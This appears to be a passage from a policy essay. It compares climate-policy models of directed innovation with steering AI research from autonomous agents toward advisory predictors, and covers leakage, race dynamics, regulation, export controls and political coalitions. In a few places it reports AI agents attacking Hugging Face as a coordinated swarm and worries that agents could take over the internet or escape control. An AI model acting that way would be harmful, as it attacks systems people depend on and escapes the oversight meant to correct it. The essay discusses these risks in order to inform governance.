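| Carbon tax, or tax on dirty research | Fails if Southern clean technology is far enough behind. The industry and its research move South |
| Subsidy for clean research | May fail if the South already makes only the polluting good |
| Temporary research subsidy and tariff | Works if the environment starts in good enough condition |
| Research subsidy, when firms can easily use an invention in both countries | Can work without a tariff |

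The tariff keeps the South from specialising in the polluting good while the North learns to make it cleanly. Later, the North exports that good and the South moves into the other good. Without the tariff, a carbon tax may speed up environmental damage by shifting research to the South, where most research goes into polluting technology.

Estimates of leakage vary widely. Hémous cites a study in which 20% of the emissions that rich countries cut would reappear elsewhere, and border taxes would prevent half of that. Other models give figures from below zero to above 100%. One study of real data found that countries that committed to the Kyoto Protocol cut their domestic emissions by about 7%, but emissions from everything they consumed did not change.

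### Who would copy advisers, and who would sell agents

American companies lead in AI, and foreign developers copy them quickly, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models. If the leaders put their best work into predictors, others would probably copy those too, at least to serve customers who accept advice instead of finished work.

However, AI looks much more like the energy model with trade. A customer in Ohio can use an agent that runs in Singapore. If American companies stopped selling agents, foreign developers could take over their customers and use the revenue to improve agents further. A charge on agents made at home would do little to prevent this. A charge on every agent sold to domestic customers, wherever its developer is, would work more like Hémous's tariff. It would still miss agents that businesses download and run themselves, and downloadable models are common. According to *Mutually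 Assured Deregulation* (2025), developers released 65.7% of 2023's foundation models as open source.

Leakage does less harm in AI than in energy when the damage from AI is local. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is emitted, but an agent that makes errors in a hospital's records mostly harms that hospital's patients. A country that kept agents out of its hospitals would avoid those accidents even if every agent company moved abroad. That policy would not protect it from foreign agents that break into its computers, or from a loss of control over agents elsewhere.

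The last row of the table gives more reason for hope about AI, since developers anywhere can use a new training method as soon as they know it. A country that wanted others to adopt its predictors would therefore publish its methods, though agent developers could then borrow from those methods too.

Canada and Germany are in a harder position than the North in these models, because they fund LawZero but do not lead in AI. In *The Unilateral Implementation of a Sustainable Growth Path with Directed Technical Change*, van den Bijgaart (2015) considered a climate coalition whose non-members do most of the world's innovation. Such a coalition has to move clean production to the non-members so that their inventors have a reason to improve it. For Canada and Germany, that might mean buying predictors from American or Chinese companies rather than protecting a domestic producer.

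### Why rivals take risks

Even developers who want to be careful may feel they can't afford it. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy computing power and divide it between making a system perform better and making it safer. Performance p and safety s depend on the computing power X that goes into each:

p = B × X(p)^β

s = A × X(s)^α × p^(−θ)

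Here, s is the odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning a prize, but a disaster hurts everyone.

When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If cheaper chips led the developer to double both kinds of spending, that chance would fall to 77% if θ were 1.5 and rise to 83% if θ were 0.5. Nobody has measured θ for agents, so the safety case for taxing computing power depends on an unknown value. If θ is lower for predictors than for agents, as Bengio's group would presumably expect, a government should want chips to be cheap for predictor research and expensive for agent research.

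In this model, subsidizing computing power for the slightly more cautious of two developers often makes disaster more likely, because the other cuts back on safety to keep up. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes disaster less likely, because its rivals cannot compete and it is free to be safe. That result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that also wanted advanced AI sooner for its own sake might spend the subsidy on speed. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

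All the developers in the model want to win, but LawZero does not. A grant to LawZero gives agent companies no reason to cut corners on safety as long as they lose no customers to its predictor. The pressure to cut corners would begin when the predictor started to succeed, so a government might need safety rules for agents most when its subsidy was working.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first drafted in December 2025, reached a bleaker conclusion. Two rivals decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence worth V. Deploying costs I and goes safely with probability π. Otherwise a disaster costs each of them D. If the one who comes second gets a share S of the value, the payoffs are

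Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from a disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it cancels out when the player compares the two. With S at zero, each player would rather lead whenever V exceeds I/π. If I is 10, π is 80% and D is 200, a player would rather lead once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only above 62.5, and for the two players together only above 112.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 62.5 the "suicide region". Doubling D to 400 widens this region but doesn't change the value of V at which a player would rather lead.

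A player who trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it estimates its own chance of success at 80% and the rival's at 75%, and D is 200, it would rather deploy a system worth almost nothing than let the rival deploy first.

These results depend on the assumption that a rival will deploy if you don't. If waiting might lead the rival to wait too, the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison between deploying and waiting. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before a race begins and restraint is stable if the harm from disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. In practice, the outcome therefore depends on whether rivals can still see and influence each other's choices. Tan thinks monitoring would calm the race while both sides were far from the goal, but could set off a sprint near the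 end.

In the example, liability of 400 for an unsafe deployment would delay deployment until society as a whole could expect to gain from it. A treaty that gave the follower 44% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan accepts that nobody could put up collateral for twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller sums would still help with smaller disasters. A good predictor might also help, because if it already provided most of what people wanted from an agent, the extra prize for deploying the agent would shrink. But in the example the prize would have to fall below 12.5 to stop the race, and a predictor would do little to reduce a prize that consisted of military dominance.

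Companies can also undermine safety without being rivals. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), one company builds a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medicine. Each can spend money on safety, and safer products earn more. If they split the revenue equally and have the same costs, each adds 0.25 units of safety without regulation, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires only the second company to ensure that total safety reaches 0.4, the model builder can stop spending on safety because the law obliges its partner to make up the difference, and the total falls to 0.4.

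The result changes when the rules cover both companies. If the model builder must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies' profits rise by a third. Neither company would have spent that much on safety with only a promise from the other. A one-sided rule backfires only if the model builder moves first and its partner can replace the missing safety work. A country that imports AI could easily end up with such a rule, since its own hospitals' suppliers are simpler to regulate than a foreign model builder. It could reduce the risk by admitting only models that met a standard before anyone adapted them.

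### Chips, data and unintended redirection

US export controls have already changed AI research in China, though not in the direction the United States wanted. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and over the next two years it tightened the rules. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adjusted. DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which NVIDIA had designed to comply with the first rules, and worked on methods that needed less computing power.

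Hicks would have expected developers to economise on computing power once it became scarce, as American inventors did with energy after the oil shocks. However, the evidence from DeepSeek is a single case, and the company might have worked on efficient methods even with unlimited chips, because they save money either way. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, which found that those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. That sample is small, and governments were subsidising chip makers during the same years.

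In Europe the scarce input was personal data. Since 2018 the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, has limited how companies collect and reuse it. The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and his co-authors found that AI patenting in Europe then shifted towards methods that need less data. Patents cover only part of AI research, but the privacy law resembles a steering policy more than the chip controls do, because it applied to the inventors' own market.

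In both cases, researchers responded by finding ways to use less of whatever the government had made scarce. A rule that required human approval for an agent's actions would make human attention scarce. Some developers would design clearer summaries so that people could make good decisions faster. Others would find ways to have a person approve a hundred actions with one click. A government would have to test whether reviewers still caught mistakes, because otherwise the rule might encourage the second kind of research instead of the first.

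Chip controls would also be a poor way to favour advisers abroad. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that they provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale or to prevent access through cloud services. Even a perfect check on the buyer would not show whether the chip was running an agent or a predictor.

More recently, the United States has restricted models themselves. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Such episodes give other governments a reason to pay for their own models, and they are likely to want agents as capable as the ones they lost.

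### Slowing down without changing direction

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and gave two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months.

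The plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access to check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This would need government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance. Amodei says the steps need not happen in strict order.

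None of this would redirect research. Companies would keep building agents, with more time to make each one safe. Amodei wants that time partly because today's models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and moving researchers from agents to predictors would cut off that source of insight. Still, a slower pace would make redirection cheaper. In the earlier illustration, where agents improved twice as fast as less agentic systems, slowing agents to the same rate as those systems would cut the opening subsidy from 81% of research costs to 62%, and its length from about seven years to four. Evaluators inside the companies could also see what researchers were working on, which patents do not show.

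Amodei's commitment also partly tests Tan's prediction that smaller disasters will not slow the race. The Hugging Face attack changed what the head of a leading company said, and OpenAI's chief scientist asked companies to slow down in the same month. But Anthropic committed only to the evaluators and did not promise to slow down alone. Amodei also repeats the reasoning Tan warns about, that refusing to build the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

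Anthropic had already asked for binding audits of the most advanced models in June. That month, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described how the company portrayed AI as a strategic weapon. A company that asks for regulation may be sincere and still benefit from it. In Laufer and colleagues' model, companies would pay to be regulated, provided the rules also bound their partners.

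Other parts of the industry have organised against regulation. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The federal government has restricted foreigners' access to advanced AI while resisting limits at home and buying agents for its own armed forces. China's AI Plus plan includes targets for spreading agents. Neither government has much reason to accept limits on agents if the other could ignore those limits.

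For that reason, the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies is too narrow for risks as large as those Amodei describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and an international body that could restrict the most dangerous systems. The energy models support the concern about leakage, but they also suggest that a coalition can have some effect before everyone joins if it includes the technological leaders and others want to copy what it develops.

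*Mutually Assured Deregulation* questions how much a national lead is worth. Knowledge spreads through open models and people who change jobs, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. If rivals catch up within months, a country gains little lasting advantage by racing. But if the country stopped racing, the same rivals could take over the market for agents just as quickly.

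### Who would defend the policy

Clean-energy policy lasted partly because the people who benefited from it wanted to keep it. Political scientists such as Jonas Meckling have argued that subsidies for green industries build coalitions for stricter climate rules later. Germany's 20-year feed-in tariffs gave homeowners, farmers and installers an income that depended on the law. In August 2024, 18 US House Republicans asked their leaders to preserve clean-energy tax credits that most of their party opposed, because companies were investing in their districts. Such supporters can make a policy harder to repeal, but they can't guarantee that it survives. Congress cut many of the credits in July 2025.

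Makers of less agentic systems are a much weaker group so far. LawZero has a few dozen staff and nothing to sell. The largest sellers of AI advice also sell agents, so they would gain little from a rule that moved customers from one product to the other. Solar manufacturers compete with coal, but LawZero's planned guardrail would earn more as companies used more agents. The outside evaluators in Amodei's plan would also depend on agents. LawZero and the evaluators might therefore lobby for safer agents but not for fewer of them.

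A commitment to buy diagnostic advisers would create companies with more to lose from autonomous agents. They would have staff, clinical data and hospital contracts that depended on keeping a person in charge, and an agent that worked without one would compete with them directly. This is a reason to fund some companies that sell only advisers, even if a larger company that sells both advisers and agents would do better in the trial.

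Professionals are probably the more powerful allies. Doctors' organisations have for decades kept nurse practitioners from taking over doctors' work, and they could resist software in the same way. But they would be trying to protect doctors' jobs, which only partly overlaps with preventing harm. They might oppose a predictor that let nurses diagnose patients, even if it did little on its own, and accept an autonomous agent that handled doctors' billing. Insurers that pay for agents' accidents would have a more direct interest in how much harm agents cause, but they could also profit from selling cover for agents if they could price the risk.
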